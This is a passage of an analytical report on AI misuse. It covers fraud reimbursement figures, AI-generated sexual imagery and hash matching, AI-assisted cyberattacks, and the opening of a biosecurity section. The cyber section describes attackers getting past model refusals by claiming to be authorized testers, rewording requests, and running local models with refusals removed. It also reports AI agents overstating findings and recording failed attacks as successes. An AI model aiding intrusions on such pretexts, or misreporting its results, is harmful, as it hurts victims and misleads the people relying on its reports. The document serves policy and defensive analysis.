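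The rule took effect for every company at the same time, so there was no comparison group. Frontier Economics relied partly on which companies improved most. Before the rule, the companies with the worst records received 25 to 40 times as much scam money, relative to their total payments, as those with the best. The five worst then cut their rates by 52–94%, while the five best cut theirs by at most 23%. This would be expected if the rule worked, because the worst companies had the most to lose. Some of the improvement may be regression to the mean, since a company with an unusually bad 2023 would probably have improved anyway. But that seems unlikely to explain such large reductions at all five.

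UK Finance reports the opposite trend, a 19% increase in losses in 2025. Much of the disagreement arises because Frontier Economics assigns a scam to the month the victim paid, while UK Finance uses the date the bank closed the claim. If someone paid a fake investment company in early 2024 and the bank closed the claim in 2025, Frontier Economics would place the scam before the rule and UK Finance would place it after.

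To compare the two periods fairly, Frontier Economics counted only losses that victims reported within six months, but investment scams may take 18 months on average to report. UK Finance (2026) objected that the resulting picture is incomplete because it misses many investment and romance scams. The 21% reduction is therefore good evidence about scams that people discover quickly, but the evidence is weak for slower scams, which cost victims the most.

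Slow reporting doesn't easily explain the latest increase. People usually notice fairly soon if something they bought never arrives, and purchase scams cost £66 million in the first half of 2026, compared with £118.1 million in all of 2025. Losses to advance fee scams rose 73%. But the regulator's data show that banks closed about 58,400 refundable claims in the first quarter of 2026, 6% fewer than in the third quarter of 2025, so part of the growth may be in fraud that the rule doesn't cover. Frontier Economics' data end in September 2025, so it is not yet clear whether the reduction lasted.

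The benefits were also modest compared with the costs. Frontier Economics estimates that payment companies spent an extra £44–56 million a year on prevention and administration, which leaves a net benefit of £17–29 million. If it adds an estimated reduction in scams not yet reported, and attributes the whole increase in international scams to the rule, the result ranges from a £4 million loss to an £8 million gain. Frontier Economics still thinks the rule was worthwhile, because fraud would probably have grown without it.

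According to Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026), the regulator planned to open a consultation in December 2026 on changes to the rule, partly because refunds still vary a lot between companies.

### Where the frauds began

UK Finance also publishes data on where authorized frauds started. The figures below are for 2025.

| Where the fraud began | Share of cases | Share of losses |
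|---|---|---|
| Online | 66% | 32% |
| Phone calls and texts | 17% | 28% |
| Email | 1% | 7% |
| Other | 5% | 8% |
| Unknown | 11% | 24% |

Online fraud is common but often involves small sums, such as the price of a fake concert ticket. In the first half of 2026, online sources accounted for 58% of cases and telecom networks for 16%, and each accounted for 33% of losses.

Email accounts for a tiny share of authorized fraud, so even a perfect email filter would probably prevent little of it. The filter would prevent more unauthorized fraud, because phishing emails are one way to steal passwords and card details.

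These figures are rough. They cover only a subset of cases and depend on what victims remember, and UK Finance can't check individual reports. Its members also have an interest in the result, because banks pay for the refunds without any contribution from platforms or telecom companies, which UK Finance is campaigning to change. Independent figures may follow, since the regulator has promised to publish data by the end of 2026 on the platforms scammers use, according to the Payment Systems Regulator's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme*.

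Banks can also help platforms find scams earlier. In one test, UK Finance shared intelligence with a major platform, which then detected 30% more fraudulent advertisements. Mobile networks have started sending banks live signals of possible scams.

### Cryptocurrency

Suppose a woman believes she is investing £5,000 with an adviser she met online. The adviser tells her to open an account at a genuine cryptocurrency exchange, a company that swaps ordinary money for digital currency. She transfers the £5,000 there from her bank, buys bitcoin and sends it to an address the adviser controls. Her bank sees only the transfer to the exchange, which looks like an ordinary investment. The name check finds no mismatch because the money is going where she intended. No bank can reverse the bitcoin payment once the network has confirmed it.

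She may not get a refund either, because the first payment went to an exchange and the second didn't go through a bank. Some banks limit or block transfers to exchanges, but this also stops honest investors.

Frontier Economics estimates that authorized scam payments to exchanges rose from about £59 million in 2023 to £153 million in 2025. The estimate is rough because it scales up survey answers from 13 companies that handle 56% of Faster Payments. The increase began in 2023, well before banks had to refund victims, so it can't all be due to scammers avoiding the new rule. International scam payments from personal accounts also rose, from £21 million to £60 million. These had been fairly stable until 2023, so avoidance of the rule is a more plausible explanation for their rise.

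The cryptocurrency exchange can also check for signs of fraud, such as a new customer sending everything she buys to an outside address. It can compare that address with ones that earlier victims reported. Bitcoin transactions are public, so investigators can often trace the money even though they can't reverse the transfer. But a scammer can create a new address for free, which makes addresses even easier to replace than mule accounts.

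It is unclear how many of these scams involve AI, because UK Finance's fraud statistics have no AI category. City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims* (2026) reports UK Finance's view that AI has created a "lower barrier for entry" for scammers. Banks' reports in Open Banking Limited's *Open Banking Payments and Fraud Monitor June edition 2026* suggest that fraud is becoming more sophisticated without changing fundamentally.

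BioCatch found 62% more scam attempts in 2025 at nine UK financial institutions, while UK Finance's count of successful authorized frauds rose only 7% that year. The two figures cover different institutions, and BioCatch's software may have become better at detecting attempts. If both figures described the same accounts and detection had not changed, the share of attempts that succeeded would have fallen by about a third, meaning defenses had improved almost enough to offset the extra attempts.

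The most direct evidence on cryptocurrency comes from Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments. In early 2026 it reported that scam operations that had paid sellers of AI tools took in about 4.5 times as much money, on average, as those that had not. This doesn't show that AI caused the difference, because large, successful operations can afford more tools of every kind. A scammer who downloads an open-weight model for free also leaves no payment to trace, so Chainalysis would count that scammer among those with no link to AI.

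## Sexual images made with open image models

Part of the harm from a fake sexual image happens as soon as someone makes it, whereas a bank can prevent most of the harm from a scam by stopping the payment. If the person uses a local model, no later checkpoint can detect the image until they send or post it.

Child sexual abuse material is illegal to make or possess in many countries, whether photographed or computer-generated, so consent is irrelevant to filtering it. But whether an intimate image of an adult is acceptable depends on that person's consent, which neither a model nor a filter can determine from the image.

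The law on images of children also has gaps. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026) explains that the UK bans AI-made abuse images even when they aren't realistic, while the EU has no uniform ban on these images. In the US, 45 states have laws against AI-made abuse images, but a federal district court has ruled that the Constitution may protect purely private possession.

### Why open models add risk here

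In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor and colleagues found that open models pose a considerable marginal risk of sexual images being made without consent. They treat fine-tuning a model to make intimate images of a specific person as a new risk, and warn that AI-made child abuse material may overwhelm the police.

An earlier post in Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, *Are open foundation models actually more risky than closed ones?*, acknowledged that people had used open models to make "vast amounts" of both kinds of image. It still recommended acting downstream of the model. Its example was Civitai, a site for sharing image models, where users could offer rewards for the best model for making pornography of a real person.

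The Internet Watch Foundation, a UK charity with legal permission to search for and assess child abuse images, found that open models running locally remain offenders' "tool of choice". Some dark web forums ban users who try to make the images with hosted models such as xAI's Grok Imagine. Forum members worry that the company running the model could keep records and identify them.

Monitoring by model providers therefore seems to deter these offenders, but they can use open models instead. They customize these models with LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that needs little computing power and stores its changes in a small separate file. One forum offered 202 custom models in December 2025, including some that reproduced the likenesses of known abuse victims. The files work offline and are easy to copy.

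In the formula used earlier for scams, the later checkpoint's miss rate, m, is 1 when someone makes an image on their own computer, so every image the provider would have stopped gets made. But if most offenders already use local models, the provider's catch rate, u, is close to zero for them, and a new open model adds risk mainly by making the images more realistic or the tools easier to use.

A provider's ability to monitor a hosted model doesn't by itself make the model safe. The foundation cites a study estimating that Grok generated about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days. It also found offenders who hid their purpose when asking hosted chatbots for help setting up local image models. Those conversations may be among the few traces of this misuse that a provider could still find.

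### How many images the hotline finds

According to the Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*, the charity recorded 449,298 images of child sexual abuse in 2025, of which 4,586 (1%) were AI-generated. It also found 3,443 AI-generated videos, up from 13 in 2024. Of the 3,443 videos, 65% were in the most severe legal category, compared with 43% of the other criminal videos it assessed.

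In the first half of 2026 the foundation found 6,310 AI-generated images. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) compares this with a 2025 total of 4,512, which is slightly below the foundation's own figure for that year. Analysts were finding AI images at nearly three times the 2025 rate by either total.

The number of images can grow much faster than the number of places where analysts find them. The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) cites 491 reports containing realistic AI-made material in 2025, up from 193 the year before. The number of reports rose about 2.5-fold while the number of videos rose 265-fold, so a few prolific creators may account for much of the increase in videos.

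The hotline's analysts count an image as AI-generated only if its source or the file's metadata indicates this, so they probably miss some of the most realistic ones. They also can't see what people keep offline or exchange through encrypted networks. In a study of 11 countries by UNICEF, ECPAT and INTERPOL, at least 1.2 million children disclosed that someone had turned pictures of them into sexual deepfakes in the past year. If that is even roughly right, the analysts see only a tiny part of the problem.

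### Recognizing an image

Platforms can check uploads against a list of known abuse images without holding the images themselves. They use hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from a file. An ordinary hash changes completely if one pixel changes, so platforms also use perceptual hashes, which change little when someone resizes or compresses a picture.

A simple perceptual hash shrinks an image to an 8 × 8 grid of gray squares and records whether each square is brighter than average, which gives 64 ones and zeros. The hash of a compressed copy might differ from the original's in two or three places, while two random hashes differ in about 32. If a platform accepts up to five differences as a match, the chance that two random hashes match is about 1 in 2 trillion.

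That is tiny, but platforms make a huge number of comparisons. The Internet Watch Foundation added 317,101 images and videos to its hash list in 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. A platform that compared a billion uploads a day with just those entries would get about 140 false matches daily. The simple method would do worse than this because real pictures aren't random. Real systems use longer fingerprints.

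A larger problem is that a newly generated image doesn't match anything on the list. Once analysts find a realistic AI image, they add it to the list as they would a photograph, and platforms can block later copies. If an image would be shared 1,000 times and an analyst finds it after the tenth, matching could stop up to 99% of the sharing. But if an offender makes a new image for each recipient, matching stops none of the sharing.

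Classifiers can help detect these images because they estimate what a picture shows and don't need an earlier copy to match it against. They can mistake an innocent family photo for a sexual image, so someone should review what they flag. They also can't determine whether the person shown consented, though a platform can avoid that question by banning all nudity.

Finding more images also gives the police more to investigate. The foundation's analysts can often recognize an AI image only because they know the victim and that the scene never happened. Police without that knowledge may spend days looking for a child who doesn't exist while a real child is still in danger.

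### Blackmail and reports from victims

An image can do harm even if its maker never publishes it. Girls have told the foundation that blackmailers used AI to turn ordinary photos of them into nude images. The girls were terrified that their parents or friends would see the images.

Children in the UK can submit sexual images of themselves to a service called Report Remove. The Internet Watch Foundation reviews the images and works to have them removed. In the first half of 2026, 420 reports involved images that the child believed someone had faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026). Some of these fakes may have been made with ordinary editing software rather than AI.

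A victim who receives the image from a blackmailer can report it before anyone posts it, and platforms that receive its hash can block it. This is one of the few ways a platform can recognize an image that has never appeared in public. But the blackmailer can make a different fake from the same photo, and many victims may be too ashamed to report it.

If the messages are end-to-end encrypted, any check for the threat itself would have to run on the user's phone, as WhatsApp's scam warnings do. The Internet Watch Foundation's *'Sextortion' Reports Hit Record High Among UK Under 18s* (2026) calls for swift action on technology that blocks nudity. It also says that reports of sexual blackmail in 2026 have already passed the 2025 total, with 95% involving boys. That count includes blackmail with real images.

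### Following the money

Civitai sells users an on-site currency, Buzz, which they spend on generating images. This made it vulnerable to pressure from the companies that process its card payments. In spring 2025, that pressure led it to ban several kinds of sexual content, including depictions of incest. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reports that it also stopped people from making money from content depicting real people and made such content harder to find.

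Despite these changes, Civitai announced on May 20 that its processor would stop handling card payments on May 23, leaving users unable to buy Buzz or start memberships, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*. An update to Civitai's *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025) shows that the processor stopped a day early. Civitai promised to accept cryptocurrency and bank payments within a week and cards again the next month.

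*Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that Civitai banned all content depicting real people before the end of May. Civitai still had no card processor in mid-July. Around then, another image site, Tensor.Art, announced its own temporary restrictions, citing card companies' demands.

The timing suggests that pressure from payment companies led to the ban, though Civitai also blamed stricter regulation, and a US law on intimate images had passed that month. The ban made it harder to find new models of real people, but anyone who had already downloaded a model could keep using it.

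Payment companies don't apply this pressure very precisely. Some of the content they pushed Civitai to remove was fiction involving no real person. An adult industry representative complained to 404 Media that the processor Stripe bans sex workers but profits from AI platforms that exploit their images. Mastercard's *Clarifying recent headlines on gaming content* (2025) describes a narrower rule, which allows all lawful purchases on its network but requires merchants to block illegal adult content.

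"Nudify" services, which turn a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude, also depend on other companies to get paying customers. An app store can refuse to list one and a social platform can refuse to advertise it, but the service can still run as a website. Advertising checks sometimes fail. The Independent reports that in 2025 the foundation saw AI-made child abuse material in advertisements on mainstream social media. The foundation also found subscription sites that let customers generate images from models of children, some clearly based on known victims.

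Card companies can't affect much of the rest. One seller quoted by the foundation accepts only the cryptocurrency Litecoin. On dark web forums, the best-known creators mostly give their images away to gain a reputation, so there is usually no payment to stop.

### Duties to remove images

In the US, the Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images, including AI-made ones, of identifiable people without their consent. It also requires platforms that host users' content to let people request removal. Platforms must remove an image and any known identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request, according to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026), which began enforcing this duty on May 19, 2026. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) reports that each violation can cost a platform $53,088.

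This solves the consent problem by letting the victim say that they didn't consent. But the victim has to find the image first, and 48 hours is long enough for many people to save it. A second fake made from the same photo may need another request because it isn't an identical copy. The FTC has advised companies to use hashing to keep removed images from reappearing, according to the National Law Review.

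The UK's Crime and Policing Act, which became law on April 29, 2026, also sets a 48-hour limit and requires companies to prevent re-uploads, according to MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026). The re-upload requirement should spare victims from reporting the same image repeatedly.

### Laws against the tools

The UK act also makes it a crime to make, possess or supply an image generator designed to produce child sexual abuse material or fake intimate images, according to Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety*. The maximum sentence for the child abuse generators is five years. This is one of the few measures that apply directly to a local model. Police who seize a computer can bring charges over the model itself, though they still need a reason to seize the computer.

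An EU ban on AI systems that generate either kind of image took effect on December 2, 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* describes an exception for systems with adequate technical safeguards. The Next Web's *Brussels strikes deal to thin out AI Act and outlaw nudification apps* says the ban covers tools whose primary purpose is to make such images, but the law firm Paul Weiss says it also extends to providers of general-purpose AI.

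If it does, regulators will have to decide whether an open-weight model's safeguards are adequate when a user can remove them by fine-tuning. The ban is only days old, so there is no evidence yet of how they will decide. The UK has announced plans to let bodies such as the Internet Watch Foundation test whether models can make sexual images of children, but it doesn't require companies to test before release.

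### What each checkpoint reaches

| Part of the harm | Who can act | What they miss |
|---|---|---|
| Creation | Hosted model providers; police who seize a device | Images made privately on a local model |
| Private threats | Victims who report; software on the victim's phone | Victims who stay silent; new fakes from the same photo |
| Circulation | Platforms, using hashes, classifiers and removal requests | New images until someone finds them; offline and encrypted sharing |
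| Sale | Card processors, app stores and advertising platforms | Cryptocurrency payments; images people give away |

Detection after an image is made works best against repeated circulation of a known image, and payment companies can make it harder to run a business that sells such images openly. Neither replaces a model provider's ability to block an image before it is made. Providers no longer have that ability with offenders who already use local models, and closing those offenders' hosted accounts doesn't restore it.

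## Cyberattacks assisted by AI

A hacker who breaks into a hospital's network has to get past the hospital's own defenses, while someone who makes a fake image on their own computer meets no checkpoint until they share it. But those defenses protect only the hospital, whereas a large email provider or bank monitors accounts for millions of customers. Most organizations have to detect intruders themselves or pay someone to do it.

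### Defenses that each organization runs for itself

Hackers can get into an organization's systems by phishing for an employee's password, though an email filter may block the phishing email. They can also connect directly to a machine that faces the internet and exploit a flaw in its software or try weak passwords. No email provider or bank handles that connection. An internet provider carries it but usually can't tell it from an ordinary visit.

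Patching is usually the cheapest defense. When someone finds a flaw in a program, its maker writes a corrected version, and every organization that uses the program has to install it. Security software on laptops and servers looks for malware or for behavior typical of it, such as suddenly encrypting thousands of files. Network monitoring looks for unusual connections between machines, such as a receptionist's computer connecting to the patient database at 3 a.m. and copying all of it. If an intruder gets through anyway, the organization begins incident response, which means disconnecting the affected machines, changing passwords, working out what the intruder took and restoring what it can from backups.

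These defenses work whether the attacker is a person or a model, but they depend on speed. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a company installs patches 30 days after they come out. If hackers need 20 days to turn a newly published flaw into a working attack, the company is exposed for 10 days. If AI cuts the 20 days to 2, the company is exposed for 28 days, even though it patches as quickly as before. Jager (2026), writing for the security company Acronis, considers this faster development of attacks the real change that AI agents bring.

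Intruders also move faster once they are inside. Bloomberg Law's *Cyber Attacks Skirt Corporate Defenses With AI, Cloud Intrusions* (2026) reports that the security company CrowdStrike found attackers took 29 minutes to get from one system to another in 2025, down from 48 minutes in 2024. At the 2025 speed, a security team that needs 40 minutes to respond would be too late. CrowdStrike sells detection software, and its figures don't show how much of the change was due to AI.

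A big bank can have staff monitor its network all night, but according to a comment published by SANS, a cybersecurity training organization, many local operators of critical infrastructure in the US have no dedicated IT staff, let alone security specialists. Official advice on securing these systems has existed for nearly a decade, but operators without such staff may have nobody to carry it out.

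Some defenders see attacks on more than one victim. Security companies can compare attacks across their customers, and police can go after services that many hackers share. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes Operation Endgame, an international police effort that in June 2026 took down 106 servers and domains used to spread malware. Such takedowns don't affect attackers who don't use those services, and several of Endgame's earlier targets were back within six months, though the criminals had to spend time rebuilding.

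### The espionage campaign that Anthropic found

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using Claude to break into organizations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to hackers sponsored by the Chinese state. They targeted roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

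A person chose each target. The group's own software then divided the attack into small technical jobs and gave them to copies of Claude, which mapped networks, looked for flaws, tested stolen passwords and sorted through stolen data. The operators told Claude they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing defenses. They stepped in mainly to approve the move from scouting networks to breaking into them, and to decide what to steal. In one sequence Anthropic describes, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results.

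Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. It bases this on the speed and volume of the requests, which reached several operations per second, but doesn't explain how it counted the work. The percentage is also a poor measure of how much the people mattered, because an important decision, such as which government agency to attack, takes only a few minutes and is a tiny share of the effort.

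Each job looked legitimate in isolation, and the plan connecting them was in the attackers' own software. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted this about phishing. Anthropic still caught the group because the sustained activity eventually triggered its detection systems, but some of the break-ins had already happened by then.

Anthropic then investigated for ten days, banning accounts as it found them, notifying affected organizations and working with the authorities. The bans ended the group's access to Claude but couldn't remove the group from networks it had already entered. There is evidence that it had handed its access to those networks to other teams, who may not have needed Claude. The notifications probably helped more, since a victim who knows about an intruder can start looking for it. Anthropic doesn't say whether any victims had already noticed the intruders, or whether they got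 them out.

Outside experts disagreed about the report. According to CyberScoop, security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that it contained no indicators of compromise, which are traces, such as an attacker's internet addresses, that other organizations can search for in their own records. A consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* made the same complaint and called the report "90% Flex 10% Value". The criticism is fair, because although Anthropic shared information privately with the organizations it knew about and with industry partners, anyone else who read the report had nothing to search for. The lack of detail also makes the account hard to check.

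Beaumont also said the techniques were off-the-shelf and that existing tools can detect them. Anthropic agrees that the group relied overwhelmingly on standard open-source tools. If Beaumont is right about detection, ordinary defenses may have been enough to stop most of the attacks, but the handful of victims evidently lacked them or didn't use them well. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and NYU, said the attacks were trivial but he was worried by how much of the coordination the AI did.

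Claude also made mistakes that slowed the attackers. It often overstated its findings and sometimes reported passwords that didn't work, so people had to check its results.

### A hacker who turned to local models

Acronis' *BOSSAI*, published in November, describes the best-documented attack of 2026 that relied on local models. BOSSAI is the hacker's name for a system of 12 AI agents, some of which maintained servers while others looked for flaws and attacked.

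The hacker also used hosted models, which helped build the system but repeatedly refused to find or exploit flaws in other people's networks. Several asked for proof that the work was legal. Chinese open models also refused, and lectured him on cyber law. So he ran local models with their refusals removed, but these were less effective, and he was short of computing power. Radar Digital's *Taiwan investigates ambulance data theft using AI* (2026) says that some agents reported flaws that didn't exist or recorded failed attacks as successes. Others skipped a Honduran military base because they judged it out of scope.

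Refusals did some good here because they left the hacker with worse tools, even though he could get around them. But his AI agents still did real damage. He aimed them at hundreds of organizations in at least 11 countries, and they collected data or gained access at about 10 of those organizations, according to The Hacker News' *Taiwan-Based Hacker Used BOSSAI AI Agents to Steal Taipei Emergency Dispatch Records* (2026). The stolen dispatch records covered seven districts of Taipei and included the times and street-level locations of emergencies.

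Two groups of outsiders noticed the hacker's activity. Acronis's researchers examined what looked like a badly configured development server and found that the hacker was running his attacks from it. The server contained more than 90,000 files, including the agents' conversations and the victims' data.

Taiwan's Investigation Bureau came to the case while investigating funeral companies that had illegally obtained ambulance data, according to *駭客入侵消防救護系統！賣OHCA資訊協助殯葬業搶大體* (張, 2026), an article on the Taiwanese news site Newtalk. The bureau found that hackers had been selling details of cardiac arrests so the companies could approach a family immediately after a death. On November 12 and 13, investigators searched the homes of three suspected hackers and other people. Acronis thinks a single person ran BOSSAI, and Radar Digital cautions that its findings don't prove the three suspects took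 part in every attack. None of the three has been convicted.

The police found the hackers through their customers, which is a kind of downstream detection. But the attacks had begun in April, about seven months before the searches, and the police got this lead only because the buyers used the data in a way that attracted attention. A spy who steals a chip design and keeps quiet may never give investigators a similar lead.

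The fire department in Taoyuan, one of the victims, doesn't seem to have discovered the intrusion on its own. It tightened the connections between its systems after a tip and said it would deploy software to detect suspicious behavior on its devices.

### Who noticed the other attacks

The provider of a hosted model may not be the first to notice its misuse. The DFIR Report's *Bissa Scanner Exposed* (2026) describes hackers who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to support an operation that scanned millions of targets and broke into more than 900. Researchers learned of it from an exposed server. Uren describes a young man in Addis Ababa who hacked at least 14 companies with the help of Claude and GPT-5.2. In more than 1,000 sessions, the two models together flagged only ten violations, and he got past those by rewording his requests and insisting that he had permission.

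In a third case, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a hacker in Zhuhai, China, who used DeepSeek's model through DeepSeek's own API. He was exposed when his agent accidentally published his home directory on the internet. OpenAI had already disabled an account that it believes belonged to the same campaign, after its safeguards repeatedly refused the account's requests. The hacker did most of the work with DeepSeek, which Unit 42 thinks he chose because it was the most permissive option.

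| Attack | Main models | What the attacker achieved | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign | Hosted (Claude) | A handful of break-ins among about 30 targets | Anthropic |
| Bissa scanner | Hosted (Claude) | More than 900 break-ins | Researchers, from an exposed server |
| Hacker in Addis Ababa | Hosted (Claude, GPT-5.2) | At least 14 companies hacked | Researchers, from a copy of the hacker's files |
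| Hacker in Zhuhai | Hosted (DeepSeek) | Data from three organizations and access to 11 other systems | Unit 42, from an exposed server; OpenAI closed a linked account |
| BOSSAI | Local | Data or access at about 10 organizations | Acronis, from the hacker's server; Taiwanese police, through funeral companies |

All five cases became public through someone other than a victim, and in four of them researchers had obtained the attacker's files. As with scams and influence operations, this kind of detection mostly catches careless people. Catching a careful hacker who used a local model would depend entirely on the victims' own defenses.

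Victims sometimes detect attacks, or say they do. In July 2026, attackers used AI agents against Taiwan's government for four days, cracking 85 accounts and taking about 2,500 personnel records. *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* (2026) credits the discovery to Dream, an Israeli company. But according to CNA's *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (2026), the government said that Taiwan had detected the attacks and that the affected agencies had successfully "handled" them. Dream and the government could have detected the attacks independently, but the records were still taken.

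That attack used open-source agents such as OpenClaw, but it may still have used a hosted model. An open-source agent is only the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, and it can call a hosted model as well as a local one. The Bissa hackers used both OpenClaw and Claude Code.

### Do ordinary defenses still work?

Unlike a defender's records, an attacker's own records include the attacks that failed. Zorz (2026), in *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework*, reports on a campaign from August and September 2026 in which Chinese-speaking attackers used the open-weight models GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4. They targeted at least 19 organizations and got access or data at 10. If they targeted only 19, the defenses stopped 47% of the attacks. This is a rare estimate of a catch rate for intrusions, though it comes from one small campaign against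 targets the attackers had chosen.

At a US teachers' union, the attackers accessed more than a million members' records. They usually typed little more than a web domain and a one-line goal, then let the model work for between 20 minutes and 50 hours. They told both models that every job was authorized testing, a claim the BOSSAI hacker apparently never made, and neither model refused.

Most of the flaws were familiar, such as weak passwords, missing access checks and old bugs. The researchers concluded that AI had increased the number of attacks without making them more complex, so patching and better control of passwords and accounts still work.

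In the Zhuhai case, the hacker's agent looked up which programs had serious known flaws, downloaded published attack code and searched for vulnerable servers. It found three running outdated versions of a popular program, but a login requirement blocked the attack. The hacker's only confirmed successes came from attacks he carried out by hand. Unit 42 calls the margin of failure "narrow", because servers with weaker settings would have been vulnerable.

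The defenses work well in organizations that have set them up properly, but an attacker can use a model to check thousands of organizations for ones that have not.

### Giving defenders a head start

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of a leap in hacking ability. Through a program called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organizations so that they could secure their software. If defenses outside the model were enough by themselves, a developer could release a model that is very good at hacking and leave everyone else to deal with the consequences.

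The program uses the one part of network defense that is fairly centralized. A software maker that finds a flaw can fix it once for all its customers, including those with no security staff. If it does so before hackers have an equally capable model, they may never get to use the flaw. But customers still have to install the fix. The three servers in the Zhuhai case were running old versions even though corrected ones were available.

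Jager writes that some people took Mythos as proof that conventional defenses were finished, while others dismissed it as marketing. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but it was unclear how much Mythos helped in practice with finding them. This matters for Glasswing because defenders mainly need to find flaws, while attackers can already do a lot with flaws others have found.

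The complete restriction lasted only until June 9, when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. According to its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, safeguards send some requests to a weaker model. A company can enforce this routing only on a model it hosts.

The head start over open models may be longer. The UK government's AI Security Institute has estimated that open models are four to seven months behind, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. If Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend and open models stay four to seven months behind it, they would take 11 to 14 months from April 2026 to match its ability to exploit flaws, getting there between March and June 2027. This is a very rough estimate, and one good open release could make it wrong. The institute warns that open models'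 growing hacking skills create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

### Removing hacking skills from an open model

The Chinese company Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro because it planned to publish the model's weights and so couldn't rely on safeguards around the model. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Moonshot announced the change amid growing fears that more autonomous AI could accelerate hacking, according to *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (AsiaOne, 2026).

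The reduction is modest. The share of tasks the model failed doubled from 9.5% to 19%, which lowered its score from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of what would have been a 57.5-point improvement. The released model still scores far higher than Kimi K3.

Removing the material is probably more durable than training a model to refuse. But users can restore some of the knowledge by fine-tuning the model on hacking examples or by letting it look things up, as the Zhuhai hacker's agent did. Removing much more is also hard, because a programmer has to understand a flaw to fix it, and a model that knew nothing about flaws would be worse at writing secure software.

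Kimi K3.1 Pro has about as many parameters as Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Even at one byte each, they would take up about 2.8 terabytes, far more than an ordinary computer's memory, so few criminals could run the model at home. Unless hardware or models improve a lot, a lone hacker would have to rent powerful machines or settle for a smaller model, but a government's hackers wouldn't have this problem.

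Z.ai, another Chinese developer, shares Moonshot's concern. It delayed releasing the weights of its GLM-5.3 model because of cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. A delay gives defenders some time, but it doesn't make the model any less capable.

### Do open models help defenders more?

Uren thinks trying to keep dangerous models away from hackers is "an unwinnable battle". Ordinary hacking no longer requires the best models, and a model can't distinguish authorized security testing from crime without information about who is asking and why. Severe restrictions on hosted models would therefore mostly hinder honest users. Uren wants governments to improve security across government and business to prepare for a world in which everyone can run a model like Mythos on a desktop computer.

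Security researchers such as Niels Provos and Karsten Nohl already use open models to find bugs, even though the best closed models are more capable. A company can run an open model on confidential code without sharing it, and no provider can refuse its requests or cut it off. Defenders also have some advantages over hackers. A software maker has the full source code and can test it before release, while a hacker usually sees the product only afterwards.

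In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little risk in automated searches for vulnerabilities. That judgment needs revisiting because agents can now carry out most of an intrusion. The attacks with GLM and DeepSeek show that open-weight models can now do much of a hacker's work. They don't show how many of those attacks would have happened with a hosted model instead, and the Addis Ababa hacker did very well with hosted ones. Nobody seems to have measured whether open models prevent more break-ins than they cause.

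Open models probably help some organizations defend themselves more than others. A software company with good engineers can use one to find a flaw and fix it within days. A small fire department may gain nothing from the same model, because it already has a list of updates and nobody to install them. Many of the organizations that attackers breached in 2026 had weak passwords or known bugs, which they could have fixed without AI.

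Uren's recommendation is also more compatible with Anthropic's decision than it sounds. Uren admits securing all these systems will be "a heavy lift", which means it will take years. Restricting a model for a few months can't replace that work, but it lets software makers fix some of the worst flaws before every hacker can look for them.

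## Biological weapons and the screening of DNA orders

Biological weapons are the hardest case for leaving detection to later checkpoints, because nobody can undo the release of a disease once it is spreading. A company that fails to detect a hacker may still be able to restore its files from backups.

If someone asks a local model how to make a dangerous virus, the answer appears on their own screen. No email provider or social platform carries it, and no bank handles a payment for it. Platforms can block copies of a sexual image made with a local model once people share it, but advice about a weapon never has to be shared, so the first thing anyone else notices may be the attack. If the person had used a hosted model, its provider could have seen the questions months earlier.

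The usual reply is that, besides knowledge, an attacker needs materials, equipment and the skill to do laboratory work that often fails. Companies sell many of the materials and can check each customer's order and identity. Narayanan and Kapoor would put the defenses at these companies. Whether that is enough depends on how much of the skill a model can replace and how well the companies check.

### How much models help novices in the laboratory

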